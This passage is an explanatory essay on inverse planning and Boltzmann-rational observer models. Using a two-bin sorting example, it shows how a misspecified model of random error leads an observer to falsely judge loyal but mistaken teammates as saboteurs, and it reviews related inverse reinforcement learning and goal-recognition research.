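# Misspecified Rationality Models and False Attributions of Hostile Intent

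## Inferring what a teammate wants from what it does

In inverse planning, an observer infers an agent's goal by working out which goal would make its observed actions a sensible plan. People do this with one another all the time. Psychologists have built computer models of how they do it, and engineers use the same mathematics to let machines infer the goals of people or other machines. The method needs a model of how goals turn into actions, and since real agents make mistakes, that model has to allow for them. An observer that allows only for random slips can take a loyal but badly informed teammate for a hostile one, or a careful enemy for a clumsy friend.

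In a small example, a teammate sorts parts into two bins, one at a time. A collector empties only one bin, so parts in the other don't help the team. The teammate never sees the collection. An observer on the same team knows which bin the collector empties, watches where the parts go, and wants to know whose side the teammate is on.

### Rewards, policies and planners

A reward function assigns a number to each outcome to represent how much an agent values it. For the team, a part in the right bin is worth 1 and a part in the wrong bin is worth 0. A helper is a teammate with these same values. A saboteur has the negative of the team's values, so a part in the right bin is worth −1 to it and a part in the wrong bin is worth 0.

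Modeling malice by flipping the sign has a precedent in psychology. In *Help or Hinder*, Ullman, Baker and colleagues gave one agent a reward equal to another agent's expected reward times a weight, minus a penalty for its own moves. The agent is a helper if the weight is positive and a hinderer if it is negative. They showed 20 adults short animations of a large and a small figure in a maze and asked whether the large one wanted to reach a flower, reach a tree, help the small one or hinder it. The model's inferences correlated with people's answers at 0.83 overall and 0.81 for hindering, so the definition captures a good part of what people see as hindering, at least in animations this simple.

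A helper and a saboteur differ in their intentions, which may not match what they achieve. In *Helping and hindering as counterfactual difference-making*, Wu, Sridhar and Gerstenberg give the example of a small child who means to help with the shopping but slows it down. Inverse planning can recover the child's intention, but to find out whether the child helped, one has to ask how the trip would have gone without the child.

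A policy is a rule for choosing an action in every situation the agent may meet. To compare actions, an agent needs their action values. The action value, written Q(s, a), is the total reward the agent can expect after taking action a in state s, including both immediate and later rewards. Later rewards matter in a maze, where a step that has a negative reward now may open a door later. In the two-bin example, nothing carries over from one part to the next, so the action value of a drop is just the reward for that drop.

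The last piece is the planner, which Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) define in *Human irrationality* as a function that takes in a reward function and returns a policy. A rational planner returns the policy with the highest expected value. They call a planner irrational if, for at least one reward function, it returns a policy that does worse than the best one available. The planner contains any bias the agent has. Their biased planners include one that models people who overestimate their control over chance events and another that models people who care only about the near future.

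A teammate's behaviour depends on its reward function and its planner, and the observer sees neither. To infer the reward function from the behaviour, the observer has to assume something about the planner.

### Bayes' rule over goals

The observer starts with some view of how probable each goal is before it has seen anything. This is the prior. For each goal it then works out how probable the observed actions would be if the agent had that goal, which is the likelihood. It multiplies the two and rescales the products so that they add up to 1. The result is the posterior, the observer's degree of belief in each goal after seeing the actions. In symbols, with ∝ for "proportional to":

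P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed this as an account of how people read each other. They showed 16 participants animations of a dot moving through a maze with three marked goals, paused the animations at chosen moments, and asked how likely each goal was. In some animations, the dot walks around a wall. If the wall is solid, the detour fits two of the goals equally well, because the shortest path to either one goes around. If the wall has a gap, the same detour makes one of those two goals much less likely, because an agent that wanted it would have gone straight through. Participants' ratings shifted in this way, and so did the model's. The dot's steps were the same in both cases, but the gap made them a less sensible way to reach that goal, and this enters the calculation through the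 likelihood.

The two-bin example has only two goals, the helper's and the saboteur's. The observer assigns a prior probability of 1% to a saboteur and 99% to a helper, as one might for a team in which nearly everyone is loyal.

### Boltzmann rationality

To compute a likelihood, the observer must assume a model of how the agent plans. If it assumes perfect rationality, meaning that the agent always takes the action with the highest value, then a single part dropped in the wrong bin gives "helper" a likelihood of zero, because a perfectly rational helper would never make that mistake. The posterior probability of "helper" is then also zero, however strong the prior.

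Ramírez and Geffner met this difficulty in goal recognition, the branch of AI planning that infers an agent's goal from its actions. Their 2009 method kept only the goals for which some optimal plan fitted the observations. In *Probabilistic Plan Recognition Using Off-the-Shelf Classical Planners* (2010), they describe an agent that walks across a grid towards one of six goals by a path that is not the shortest way to any of them, so the 2009 method would have ruled out all six.

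The replacement method ranks the possible goals. For each goal, a planning program finds the lowest-cost plan that includes the observed moves and the lowest-cost plan that does not, and the likelihood falls exponentially with the difference in cost. Six steps into the walk, the plan that includes the observed moves costs about 3.2 units more than the alternative for goal A, but only about 0.8 more for goal C. If one unit of cost counts for one unit in the exponent, the observed moves have a probability of about 4% for an agent going to A and 30% for one going to C. With equal priors, C is about seven and a half times as likely as A, but A is not ruled out.

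Boltzmann rationality applies the same exponential rule to single actions. It is the assumption that

P(a | s) ∝ exp(β × Q(s, a))

where exp(x) means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. The probabilities of all the actions open to the agent in state s must add up to 1. The number β, the rationality constant, sets how reliably the agent picks better actions. At β = 0 every action gets the same weight and the agent chooses at random, whatever it wants. As β grows, the best action takes nearly all the probability, and in the limit the agent is perfectly rational. In between, the agent errs, and it errs more often where the error costs it little. Between two actions of almost equal value it is close to tossing a coin, while a ruinous action is rare.

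In the two-bin example, the observer assumes β = 2. For a helper, the right bin has weight exp(2 × 1), about 7.39, and the wrong bin has weight exp(0) = 1. The observer therefore expects a helper to pick the right bin with probability 7.39 / 8.39, or 88%, and the wrong bin 12% of the time. For a saboteur, the right bin has weight exp(−2), about 0.14, and the wrong bin has weight 1, so the observer expects it to pick the wrong bin 88% of the time.

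| | Value to a helper | Value to a saboteur | Chance a helper picks it | Chance a saboteur picks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right bin | 1 | −1 | 88% | 12% |
| Wrong bin | 0 | 0 | 12% | 88% |

The saboteur in the table also makes mistakes, and its mistakes help the team. The two columns mirror each other because the observer uses the same β for both.

A value of β can be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards. If a part in the right bin were worth 2, β = 1 would give the same percentages. Ullman and colleagues also used β = 2, but their rewards and costs were for a maze, so their choice is not evidence that a teammate at the bins errs 12% of the time.

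### Where the approach came from

Baker and colleagues trace the idea behind the formula to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that people expect an agent to pursue its desires efficiently given its beliefs, and to experiments in which infants in their first year expected a moving shape to take the efficient route to its goal. Inverse planning uses that expectation to infer an agent's goal from its actions.

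Machine learning reached the same problem through reinforcement learning, in which a system is given a reward function and has to find good behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning infers a reward function from observed behaviour. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Ng and Russell assumed that the observed behaviour was optimal and characterised all the reward functions that would make it so. There are usually many. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal.

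Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2007), therefore computed a probability for each reward function rather than a single answer, using a prior and the exponential likelihood above. They explicitly assumed that the agent tries to maximise its reward without experimenting, and that its policy does not change with time or with what it has seen so far. The second assumption makes the probability of a whole record of behaviour the product of the probabilities of the single actions, so an observer at the bins can take the drops one at a time and multiply their probabilities.

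Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued against applying the exponential to single actions. Suppose a driver likes three routes to a destination equally, and two of them share their first stretch of road. If the driver chooses action by action, the separate route gets a probability of 50% and the other two get 25% each. Ziebart and colleagues applied the exponential to whole paths instead, which makes equally rewarding routes equally likely. On GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, the most likely route under their model matched 78.8% of the distance driven, against 77.3% for the action-by-action version, a small but statistically significant gain. Both versions give the same percentages at the bins, where every part is a fresh choice between the same two actions.

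### What the observer's model leaves out

Under Dennett's principle, an agent acts efficiently *given its beliefs*. The formal model of Baker and colleagues omits this qualification because it assumes that the agent sees its whole environment, so its beliefs match the facts. They state this assumption and sketch a fuller model for later work. Ullman and colleagues assume that agents know how the world works, and they told participants that the figures knew the layout of the maze. Ramírez and Geffner assume that both agent and observer have complete information about the starting state. According to *Goal Recognition over Imperfect Domain Models* (Pereira, 2020), most methods in the field assume a complete and correct description of what actions do.

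Assuming that an agent knows how its actions change the world is a fair simplification in a maze seen from above. It is less fair for a teammate that has to act on its own world model, meaning its beliefs about those effects. The observer at the bins knows which bin the collector empties and, like the researchers, assumes that the teammate knows too.

An observer's model is misspecified when it leaves out the process that actually produced the behaviour. All models leave something out, but most omissions do no harm. The observer's model is correct if the teammate at the bins is a helper with a 12% slip rate, but misspecified if the teammate is wrong about which bin counts, because the model doesn't include helpers with mistaken beliefs.

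The kind of mistake a teammate makes matters as much as the number of mistakes. Random errors are independent across decisions, so if the helper fumbles the third part, the observer learns nothing about whether it will fumble the fourth. Systematic errors recur because their cause persists. A teammate that wrongly believes the collector empties the other bin will keep dropping parts in the wrong place, and because it never sees the collection, nothing at the bins will correct its belief. Boltzmann rationality models only random errors. Lowering β makes the observer expect more errors, but the observer still treats them as independent.

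*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind* (Alanqary, Lin and colleagues, 2021) sorts mistakes by where they arise in an agent's decision. An agent can be confused about its goal, as when someone sets out to spell a word and has the wrong spelling in mind. It can also have the right goal but plan badly, or carry out a good plan badly. Suppose a person leaves home without her keys. If she turns back after one step, an onlooker may put it down to a stray movement, but if she reaches the bus stop first, it looks much more like a failure to think ahead. The Boltzmann agent can make only mistakes like the stray movement, because the model has it work out the value of every state exactly before it acts and adds noise only when it picks the action.

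An observer of the two-bin teammate can make two kinds of mistake. A false accusation is judging a helper to be a saboteur, and missed sabotage is judging a saboteur to be a helper. The posterior is only a probability, so an observer that has to act needs a cut-off between 0 and 1. The right cut-off depends on how much each mistake would harm the team. Even an observer with a correct model can make either mistake, since a helper that slips on about one part in eight will sometimes slip several times in a row.

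## How a random-error model turns mistakes into evidence of hostility

An observer that assumes Boltzmann rationality expects a helper to make occasional mistakes and a saboteur to do harm most of the time. Every mistake therefore shifts its belief towards sabotage. The size of the shift depends on β and on how much the mistake harms the team.

### What one mistake adds

The arithmetic is easiest with odds. The odds of sabotage are the probability that the teammate is a saboteur divided by the probability that it is a helper, so a prior of 1% gives odds of 1 to 99. In this form Bayes' rule becomes a single multiplication:

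new odds = old odds × P(action | saboteur) / P(action | helper)

Take a choice between two actions, one of them worth Δ more to the team than the other. Under Boltzmann rationality a helper picks the worse action with probability 1 / (1 + exp(βΔ)). A saboteur has the opposite values, so it picks that action with probability exp(βΔ) / (1 + exp(βΔ)). The denominators cancel, and the ratio is exp(βΔ). Taking natural logarithms turns the multiplication into an addition:

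log-odds after the mistake = log-odds before it + βΔ

A correct choice has the inverse ratio, so it subtracts βΔ.

At the bins, β is 2 and a misplaced part lowers the team's reward by 1. Each misplaced part therefore adds 2 to the log-odds of hostility, which multiplies the odds by exp(2), or about 7.39.

| Wrong bins in a row | Odds of sabotage | Posterior probability of sabotage |
|---|---|---|
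| 0 | 0.01 | 1% |
| 1 | 0.07 | 7% |
| 2 | 0.55 | 36% |
| 3 | 4.1 | 80% |
| 4 | 30 | 97% |

If the observer's model is correct, these conclusions are sound. A helper that slips at random on 12% of parts puts four in a row in the wrong bin about once in 5,000 attempts, while a saboteur does so about 60% of the time. Saboteurs are rare, but not rare enough to offset that difference.

The rule gives more weight to mistakes on valuable parts. If a part is worth 3 to the team and the teammate drops it in the wrong bin, the log-odds rise by 6, as much as for three ordinary mistakes, and the posterior jumps from 1% to 80%. The justification is that a helper has more to lose on a valuable part and so will handle it more carefully. That is reasonable if the helper knows the part is valuable. If it doesn't, the observer is multiplying β by a number that didn't affect the teammate's decision.

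The rule is exact only for a choice between two actions that doesn't affect later choices. With more than two actions, the evidence from an action also depends on what else was available, although swapping one action for another that is worse by Δ still moves the log-odds by 2βΔ (at the bins, from −2 to +2). In a maze, an action's value to a saboteur includes the harm the saboteur can do afterwards, which a helper would not do. The saboteur's action values are then no longer the negatives of the helper's, so the observer has to compute each set separately.

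### When the observer's β is wrong

Suppose the teammate is a helper that errs at random on 30% of parts, while the observer assumes β = 2 and therefore expects 12%. The observer's log-odds of sabotage start at ln(1/99), about −4.6, then follow a random walk, rising by 2 with each wrong bin and falling by 2 with each right one. Once they pass 0, the observer considers the teammate more likely a saboteur than not. Two steps up bring them to −0.6 and three to +1.4, so this happens if wrong bins ever outnumber right ones by three.

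To find the chance of that, let h be the probability that the walk ever gets one step above wherever it is now. With probability 0.3 the next part goes in the wrong bin and the walk is there at once. With probability 0.7 it goes in the right bin, and the walk then has to climb two steps, each with probability h. So

h = 0.3 + 0.7 × h²

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 0.3/0.7 = 3/7. If h were 1, the walk would be certain to reach any height, which is impossible for a walk that falls on average, so h = 3/7. A climb of three steps has probability (3/7)³ = 27/343, or 7.9%.

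The right β for this helper gives it a 30% error rate, so exp(β) = 0.7/0.3 and β = ln(7/3), or about 0.85. Each wrong bin now adds only 0.85 to the log-odds, so the walk needs a net six steps up to get from −4.6 to above 0. The probability that it ever gets there is (3/7)⁶, or 0.6%.

The same calculation works for any β the observer might assume. The teammate below is always the same helper with a 30% error rate.

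| Assumed β | Error rate the observer expects from a helper | Lead of wrong bins over right ones that tips the posterior past one half | Chance that this ever happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 38% | 10 | 0.02% |
| 0.85 (correct) | 30% | 6 | 0.6% |
| 1 | 27% | 5 | 1.4% |
| 2 | 12% | 3 | 7.9% |
| 4 | 2% | 2 | 18% |
| 5 | 0.7% | 1 | 43% |

An observer with the right β has less than a 1/99 chance of ever judging a helper more likely a saboteur than not, whatever the helper's error rate. This is because the chance of climbing k steps is exp(−βk), and that judgment requires βk to exceed ln 99. This bound no longer holds if the observer overestimates β. An observer that underestimates β makes very few false accusations, but a saboteur can do more damage before it attracts suspicion.

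The false accusations tend to come early. Of the 7.9%, 2.7 percentage points come from helpers that misplace their first three parts, and 5.5 points come within the first seven. If the observer keeps watching, it will become almost certain that the teammate is a helper. Each part changes the log-odds by 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 2 = −0.8 on average, so after 50 parts they will typically be around −45. The observer eventually reaches this conclusion for any positive β as long as the helper errs less than half the time, because β sets the size of the steps but not their average direction. The wrong β therefore does lasting damage only if the observer acts the first time the posterior crosses the threshold, for example by removing the teammate.

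An observer that infers the size of the reward, as well as its sign, will get the size wrong. With enough data it will learn that the teammate picks the right bin 70% of the time. It then looks for the reward r for a correct drop that makes this probable at β = 2:

exp(2r) / (exp(2r) + 1) = 0.7

The solution is r = ln(7/3) / 2, or about 0.42, whereas the true reward is 1. Since β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, an observer that sets β too high infers a reward that is too low by the same factor. This observer underestimates how much the teammate wants to help, but still sees it as a helper.

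Theoretical work on inverse reinforcement learning often assumes that β is known. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies an observer that chooses the environments in which to watch an expert, and proves bounds on how well the inferred reward carries over to other environments. The main results assume that the observer knows the expert's β. If the observer has the wrong value, the results still hold, but with an additional error proportional to how suboptimal the expert is. As in the bins example, a wrong β makes the answer less accurate but doesn't reverse it.

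### Mistakes that share a cause

The calculations so far multiply the likelihoods of the separate drops, which is legitimate only if the errors are random.

Suppose instead that each teammate chooses a bin before the first part arrives and uses it for every part. A helper might choose the wrong one because it is mistaken about which bin the collector empties. The percentages are the same, so 12% of helpers and 88% of saboteurs choose the wrong bin. When the first part lands in the wrong bin, the odds go up by a factor of 7.39, as before, and the posterior rises to 7%. Any teammate that put the first part there, helper or saboteur, was certain to put the second there too, so the second part has a likelihood ratio of 1 and doesn't change the odds. The third and fourth parts don't change them either, so the posterior stays at 7%.

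An observer that treats the drops as independent will be 97% sure, on the same evidence, that the teammate is a saboteur. If it watches 990 helpers and 10 saboteurs, about 118 of the helpers and 9 of the saboteurs will settle on the wrong bin. After four parts, the observer will be 97% sure that each of these 127 teammates is a saboteur, but only about 7% of them are.

Watching for longer makes this worse. After the helper chooses the wrong bin ten times in a row, the observer puts the odds of sabotage at about 4.9 million to one, though the correct odds are still 1 to 13. If the helper's errors were random, the observer would have recognized it as innocent long before then, even after misjudging β. When the errors come from a fixed habit, the observer becomes more confident of sabotage with every part.

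The observer doesn't need to know in advance whether a teammate's errors are random or habitual. It can allow for both, by assuming that some share of teammates have a fixed habit and the rest choose afresh for each part. After four wrong bins in a row, it then reaches these conclusions:

| Share of teammates assumed to have a fixed habit | Posterior probability of sabotage |
|---|---|
| 0% | 97% |
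| 1% | 81% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 100% | 7% |

Allowing for even a small chance that a helper has a fixed habit greatly changes the observer's conclusion, because random error rarely produces four identical mistakes. A helper with random errors makes them once in 5,000 attempts, while a helper with a fixed habit makes them once in eight. Even if habits are uncommon, then, nearly all the helpers that produce such a run have one. An observer that rules out habits entirely is left with sabotage as the only plausible explanation.

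### Noise on whole policies

*The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) builds persistent error into the model of the agent. In the paper's example, a person can walk to work by three routes and takes route A four days in a row, although route B is the best. An observer that knows the value of each route and assumes Boltzmann rationality will still confidently predict route B for the fifth day, because it treats the four earlier choices as random errors. But real people tend to repeat themselves, which Laidlaw and Dragan attribute to consistent biases, muscle memory, limited computing power and many other factors.

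Their alternative applies the exponential to policies instead of to paths or actions:

P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π))

Here π is a policy and J(π) is its expected total reward, with later rewards counting somewhat less. The agent draws one policy from this distribution and sticks to it. The observer uses the distribution as a prior, updates it by Bayes' rule after every action, and predicts the next action by averaging over the policies that remain plausible. After four days of route A, the policies that favour route A have most of the probability, so the observer predicts route A.

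The model has a second parameter, α, that sets how consistent the policies are before accounting for rewards. Most policies nearly always take the same action in a given state when α is small, but mix all the available actions when it is large. Laidlaw and Dragan used α = 0.2, which gives fairly consistent agents.

Computing this distribution is hard because a policy specifies probabilities for every state and the number of possible policies is infinite. Laidlaw and Dragan trained a neural network that takes in the current state and a list of random numbers (1,000 for the larger experiment) and returns action probabilities, so each list gives a different policy. Training pushes the network towards varied policies that earn a high reward. They then drew 50,000 policies, let each play one game, and trained a second network to predict the next action in these games from everything before it.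 These steps use only the game's rules and reward function, with no human data.

The first test of the policy distribution used simulated people in a small grid, who walked back and forth around an obstacle to pick apples. Each person had a usual side and kept to it with a fixed probability between 50% and 100%. The policy distribution predicted the consistent walkers especially well. It also did better than Boltzmann rationality on those who chose a side at random each time, because they still walked directly to the tree and back, while Boltzmann rationality kept assigning some probability to their turning round halfway.

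The main test used Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup. Laidlaw and Dragan recorded pairs of people playing in three kitchen layouts, with each game lasting about 1,200 steps, or three minutes. Each model then predicted a player's next action from the game so far. Both the policy distribution and Boltzmann rationality used a temperature 1/β of 0.1, the highest that still let the simulated players score. In all three layouts, Boltzmann rationality was no more accurate than random guessing. The policy distribution did nearly as well as behaviour cloning, even though behaviour cloning used a network trained to copy other people's recorded games in the same kitchens.

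A large part of that gap comes from players standing still. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", so a model could score well by predicting "stay" most of the time, and a version of the policy model with no information about rewards did so. When Laidlaw and Dragan removed these actions, Boltzmann rationality improved but remained behind both the policy distribution and behaviour cloning. "No better than random" therefore overstates how badly Boltzmann rationality predicts what people do when they aren't standing still.

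They also trained automatic partners, each to play well with people as one of the models describes them, and paired these with a simulated player built from held-out human games. The partners based on the policy distribution did consistently better than those based on Boltzmann rationality. Giving them a memory of the player's earlier actions made little difference, which surprised Laidlaw and Dragan, since adapting to a particular player is the model's main advantage. They suggest this may be because partners with memory are difficult to train.

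In all these experiments, the observer knew the reward function. Laidlaw and Dragan argue that a model that predicts people better should also infer their rewards better, but they left testing this to future work. They did not try to tell helpers from saboteurs.

Putting the noise on policies does not automatically protect a helper with a bad habit. The exponent contains the total reward, so a habit that spoils four parts loses four times as much reward as a single slip. Suppose a helper at the bins chooses between "always right" and "always wrong" by this rule with β = 2, and only the four parts count. It would choose "always wrong" about once in 3,000 times. The first wrong drop would then raise the observer's probability that the helper is hostile to 97%, where it would stay. To arrive at 7%, the observer has to apply β to the average reward per part. The policy model therefore fixes the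 double counting, but the observer still needs to know how common bad habits are among helpers, which it can learn only from data on helpers.

### Fitting β to data

It is often hard to establish how rational another agent is, as Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi (2023) point out in their survey *(Ir)rationality in AI*. Many researchers who infer rewards don't try to, and either leave β out of the formula, which amounts to setting it to 1, or choose a fixed value by rule of thumb.

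Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2023), tested whether this matters. They first fitted β in a calibration phase. The observer tells a person what to aim for, watches what the person does, and picks the β that makes this behaviour most probable. Because the observer knows the goal, the behaviour gives information about β alone. They then used this β to infer rewards the observer did not know.

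Ghosal and colleagues simulated people who moved through grids of coloured cells and valued each colour differently. For calibration, each person gave feedback five times on each of four known reward functions. The observer then inferred an unknown reward function from five new pieces of feedback. The feedback could be a demonstration, a choice between two paths, or a decision about when to stop a moving robot. The researchers measured each method's regret, the true reward lost by acting on the inferred reward function instead of the real one. When the simulated people were very noisy, the fitted β led to much lower regret than the default of 1 and did about as well as the true β.

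Overestimating β did far more harm than underestimating it, and three short proofs by Ghosal and colleagues help explain why. First, if the person never makes a mistake, the true reward function is among the best explanations of the behaviour whatever β the observer assumes, so a low β does not mislead the observer. Second, the observer becomes more confident as the assumed β grows. At β = 0 it learns nothing, and as β approaches infinity it rules out every reward function under which the observed choice was not the best one. Third, if the person does make a mistake, the probability that the observer assigns to it under the true reward function shrinks exponentially as β grows. In the bins example, the observer gives a helper's wrong drop a probability of 30% at β = 0.85, 12% at β = 2 and 0.7% at β = 5.

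Five pieces of feedback is a short record, and in the bins example a β set too high misleads the observer when the record is short. Over a long record the observer infers the right goal despite the high β, but an observer that has to decide after a handful of actions may never get that far.

Ghosal and colleagues then gave their simulated people systematic biases, which no value of β describes correctly. Some cared mostly about the near future. Others judged a path by its most intense moment. A third group was optimistic or pessimistic, and planned as if good outcomes were more or less likely than they were. Fitting β reduced regret for the first two groups, though regret often remained much higher than it was for an observer that knew the bias. Fitting β made no difference for the optimists and pessimists.

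Optimism is the bias closest to the bins example, since an optimist plans with a wrong picture of what its actions will do. Ghosal and colleagues found that the best-fitting β for optimists varied a lot between reward functions, so the value from the calibration phase did not carry over to the reward they wanted to infer. When the bias was strong, no combination of reward function and β came close to matching the behaviour. For extremely short-sighted people, β was stable and the model fitted the behaviour almost perfectly, yet the observer still did worse than one that knew about the bias. Almost every reward function tested explained the behaviour equally well.

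Fitting β to the whole group would not stop the observer from accusing helpers who have a bad habit. If 12% of helpers always use the wrong bin and the rest always use the right one, 12% of the group's parts end up in the wrong bin. The best-fitting value for the group is then β = 2, which the observer had already assumed, so it accuses the same 118 helpers. The fitted model matches the total number of mistakes but doesn't capture that they all come from the same few helpers.

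Fitting β to each teammate separately detects the habit. A helper that misplaces every part during calibration gets a β of 0, the lowest value allowed, and the posterior probability of hostility then stays at 1% whatever the helper does. This prevents a false accusation, but only because the observer learns nothing more from the helper's behaviour.

To check their results on real people, Ghosal and colleagues recruited seven volunteers, who gave five demonstrations and five comparisons for each of five reward functions. They deliberately made the demonstrations hard by using slippery controls. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations and did no harm with the comparisons, in which people were already close to optimal. It helped most when the observer could choose which kind of feedback to ask for. In simulations, a choice between two paths told the observer more than a demonstration if the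 person was very noisy, and less if the person was reliable. Seven people in one kind of grid is weak evidence for the size of the benefit. The method also depends on the person sincerely pursuing the goal the observer has set, which is hard to assume of someone suspected of sabotage. Ghosal and colleagues warn against forcing all human behaviour into the Boltzmann model, especially where safety is at stake.

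*Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (Lerner, 2024) proposes a β that varies with the situation, so that an observer can expect more mistakes where the task is harder. The idea is largely untested. In a small grid, the method appeared to recover the settings of simulated agents, but Lerner did not run the planned experiments on human data. Lerner also notes that the model cannot separate what a person wants from where they are unreliable by observing that person alone, and therefore assumes several people who share a goal.

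### When no goal explains the behaviour

An observer that only compares goals with each other can be very sure of its answer even when every goal explains the behaviour badly. If a teammate puts 50 of 100 parts in the wrong bin, the evidence for and against sabotage cancels out, and the posterior probability of sabotage returns to 1%. The observer is then 99% sure the teammate is a helper, even though it expects a helper to misplace about 12 parts in 100 and puts the probability of a helper doing this badly far below one in a billion.

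Masters and Sardina (2019), in *Goal Recognition for Rational and Irrational Agents*, found the same problem in Ramírez and Geffner's method, which ranks goals by how much the observed moves add to the cost of reaching each one. The probability it gives a goal can rise as the agent behaves more aimlessly. In their example, an agent in a grid with three possible goals walks towards goal 1, reaches a cell, and loops back to it instead of continuing. With β = 1, the method gives goal 1 a probability of 96.9% when the agent first reaches the cell and 98.4% after the loop. With β = 0.1, the probability rises from 42.0% on the first visit to 48.2% on the tenth.

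This happens because the formula scores each goal as 1 / (1 + exp(β × extra cost)). At the first visit, the moves add nothing to the cost of reaching goal 1, so the 1 in the denominator holds that goal's score down to one half. The loop adds the same extra cost for all three goals. Once the extra costs are large, the 1 becomes negligible, and the ratio between two goals' scores depends only on the difference in their costs, which the loop has not changed. The ratio between goal 1 and goal 2 therefore doubles, from about 32 to about 63, and further loops leave it there.

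Masters and Sardina wanted an observer that becomes less confident when an agent behaves erratically, so it had to be able to call behaviour irrational without knowing the agent's goal. This is difficult because peeling potatoes, for example, is sensible if the goal is boiled potatoes and wasteful if it is fried eggs. They therefore call one sequence of actions strictly less rational than another only if it is less efficient whatever the goal is. Heating the oven is irrational by this standard when the candidate dishes are fried eggs, boiled potatoes and chicken soup, and so is walking in a loop.

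From this they develop a measure that estimates, from an agent's past behaviour, how far from optimal the agent is, and a formula that uses the measure to adjust the observer's confidence. The ranking of the goals stays the same, but the more irrational the agent has been, the closer together their probabilities become. The observer can treat very low confidence as a warning of possible deception. A later version, *Expecting the unexpected*, adds that the odd results already arise with slightly irrational agents, though an observer may only notice them when the agent is highly irrational.

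The measure would help the observer judge a teammate that misplaces half its parts, which looks erratic whichever side it is on, but not a helper that always uses the wrong bin. Always using the wrong bin is perfectly efficient for the saboteur's goal, one of the two candidates, so it is not irrational by Masters and Sardina's definition and gives the observer no reason to lower its confidence.

Another solution is to drop the assumption about rationality and learn from examples how the agent behaves when it pursues each goal. *GRAIL* (Elhadad, Meneguzzi and Mirsky, 2026) gives the example of a person who likes to walk to the grocery shop through a park to the north, although walking east first would be just as short. If the person sets off east, a method that assumes efficiency cannot tell whether they are going to the shop or to their workplace, whereas a method trained on their earlier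 walks will favor the workplace. In the paper's experiments on a small grid, when agents had fixed route preferences, a standard method that turns learned action values into Boltzmann-style policies performed close to random guessing, while the methods that learned from examples were almost always right.

The advantage was smaller for agents that wasted moves by turning around before every step. With six possible goals and 30% of the path visible, the best learning method scored 0.84 and the standard method 0.57, where 1 is perfect. With two goals and 10% visible, the standard method was slightly ahead, at 0.83 against 0.80, but scores varied so much between tests that this gap means little. Elhadad and colleagues had ten recorded paths for every goal and used seven of them for training. An observer at the bins would need the same for each of the teammate's two goals, including recordings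 of how this teammate sorts parts when it is trying to sabotage the team.

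## Teammates who act on false beliefs or a wrong world model

A loyal teammate that is wrong about the facts can put every part in the wrong bin while carrying out its plan perfectly. An observer can allow for this by asking which combination of goal and beliefs would make the actions sensible, not just which goal would. The mistaken belief then becomes one more hypothesis, with a prior and a likelihood. The form of the likelihood depends on who is wrong and about what.

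### Where the mistake can lie

The teammate may be wrong about the present state of the world. Suppose the collector switched bins this morning and the teammate missed the notice. It understands the job and would change bins as soon as it read the notice. A formula in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* (2024) fits this case, because each action depends on the agent's goal and on what it believed just before acting, not on the true state. If the belief stays the same throughout, the likelihood of a whole record is

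P(actions | goal) = Σ_b P(b | goal) × Π_t P(a_t | b, goal)

The sum Σ_b runs over the beliefs the teammate might hold, and the product Π_t runs over its actions. For each belief, the observer multiplies the probabilities of all the recorded actions, and only then sums over the beliefs. The low prior of a false belief therefore counts once, no matter how many wrong bins the belief explains.

The teammate may instead see everything correctly but be wrong about what its actions do. Suppose it sorts with a lever and thinks that pushing left sends a part to the left bin, when in fact the part goes right. The value of an action depends on what the action leads to, so the observer has to compute the action values with the teammate's picture of the lever, T̂, in place of the real one:

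P(a | s, goal, T̂) ∝ exp(β × Q_T̂(s, a))

It then adds up over the candidates for T̂, as it did for beliefs.

Finally, the observer may be the one who is wrong. Suppose the collector switched bins and someone told the teammate but not the observer. A helper that does its job perfectly now puts every part in what the observer thinks is the wrong bin. To avoid a false accusation, the observer has to allow for several possible worlds w, with the teammate acting on the true one:

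P(actions | goal) = Σ_w P(w) × Π_t P(a_t | w, goal)

In practice, the agent in *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind* knows its surroundings, while the observer may not. The observer lists every combination of goal and starting state, gives each a weight, and multiplies the weight by the probability of each new action.

### A helper with the bins swapped

At the bins, the teammate never sees the collection, so it makes no difference whether it missed a notice or misunderstands how the job works. In both cases it is a helper that mixes up the two bins. It values the wrong bin at 1 and the right bin at 0, and with β = 2 it picks the wrong bin 88% of the time. A saboteur does the same, because it also values the wrong bin 1 higher, and Boltzmann choice probabilities depend only on the difference between the values. Every possible record of drops is therefore equally probable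 for both.

An observer that assumes the teammate knows the bins will infer a reward with the wrong sign. It sees 12% of parts go in the right bin, and at β = 2 the reward that makes this most probable is −1, while the teammate's true reward for a collected part is +1. A wrong β would distort only the size of the inferred reward. More data will make the observer more certain of the wrong sign.

Now suppose the observer knows that 5% of helpers have the bins swapped. Its prior is 1% for a saboteur, 4.95% for a helper with swapped bins and 94.05% for a helper that knows the bins. Each wrong bin makes a helper that knows the bins 7.39 times less likely relative to the other two.

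| Wrong bins in a row | Saboteur | Helper with swapped bins | Helper that knows the bins | Saboteur, if the observer ignores swapped bins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 5% | 94% | 1% |
| 1 | 5% | 27% | 68% | 7% |
| 2 | 13% | 65% | 22% | 36% |
| 3 | 16% | 80% | 4% | 80% |
| 4 | 17% | 83% | 0.5% | 97% |
| 10 | 17% | 83% | almost 0% | almost 100% |

The probability of sabotage never rises above 17%. Once the observer has ruled out the helper that knows the bins, only the saboteur and the helper with swapped bins remain, and no drop changes the ratio between them. The ceiling is therefore

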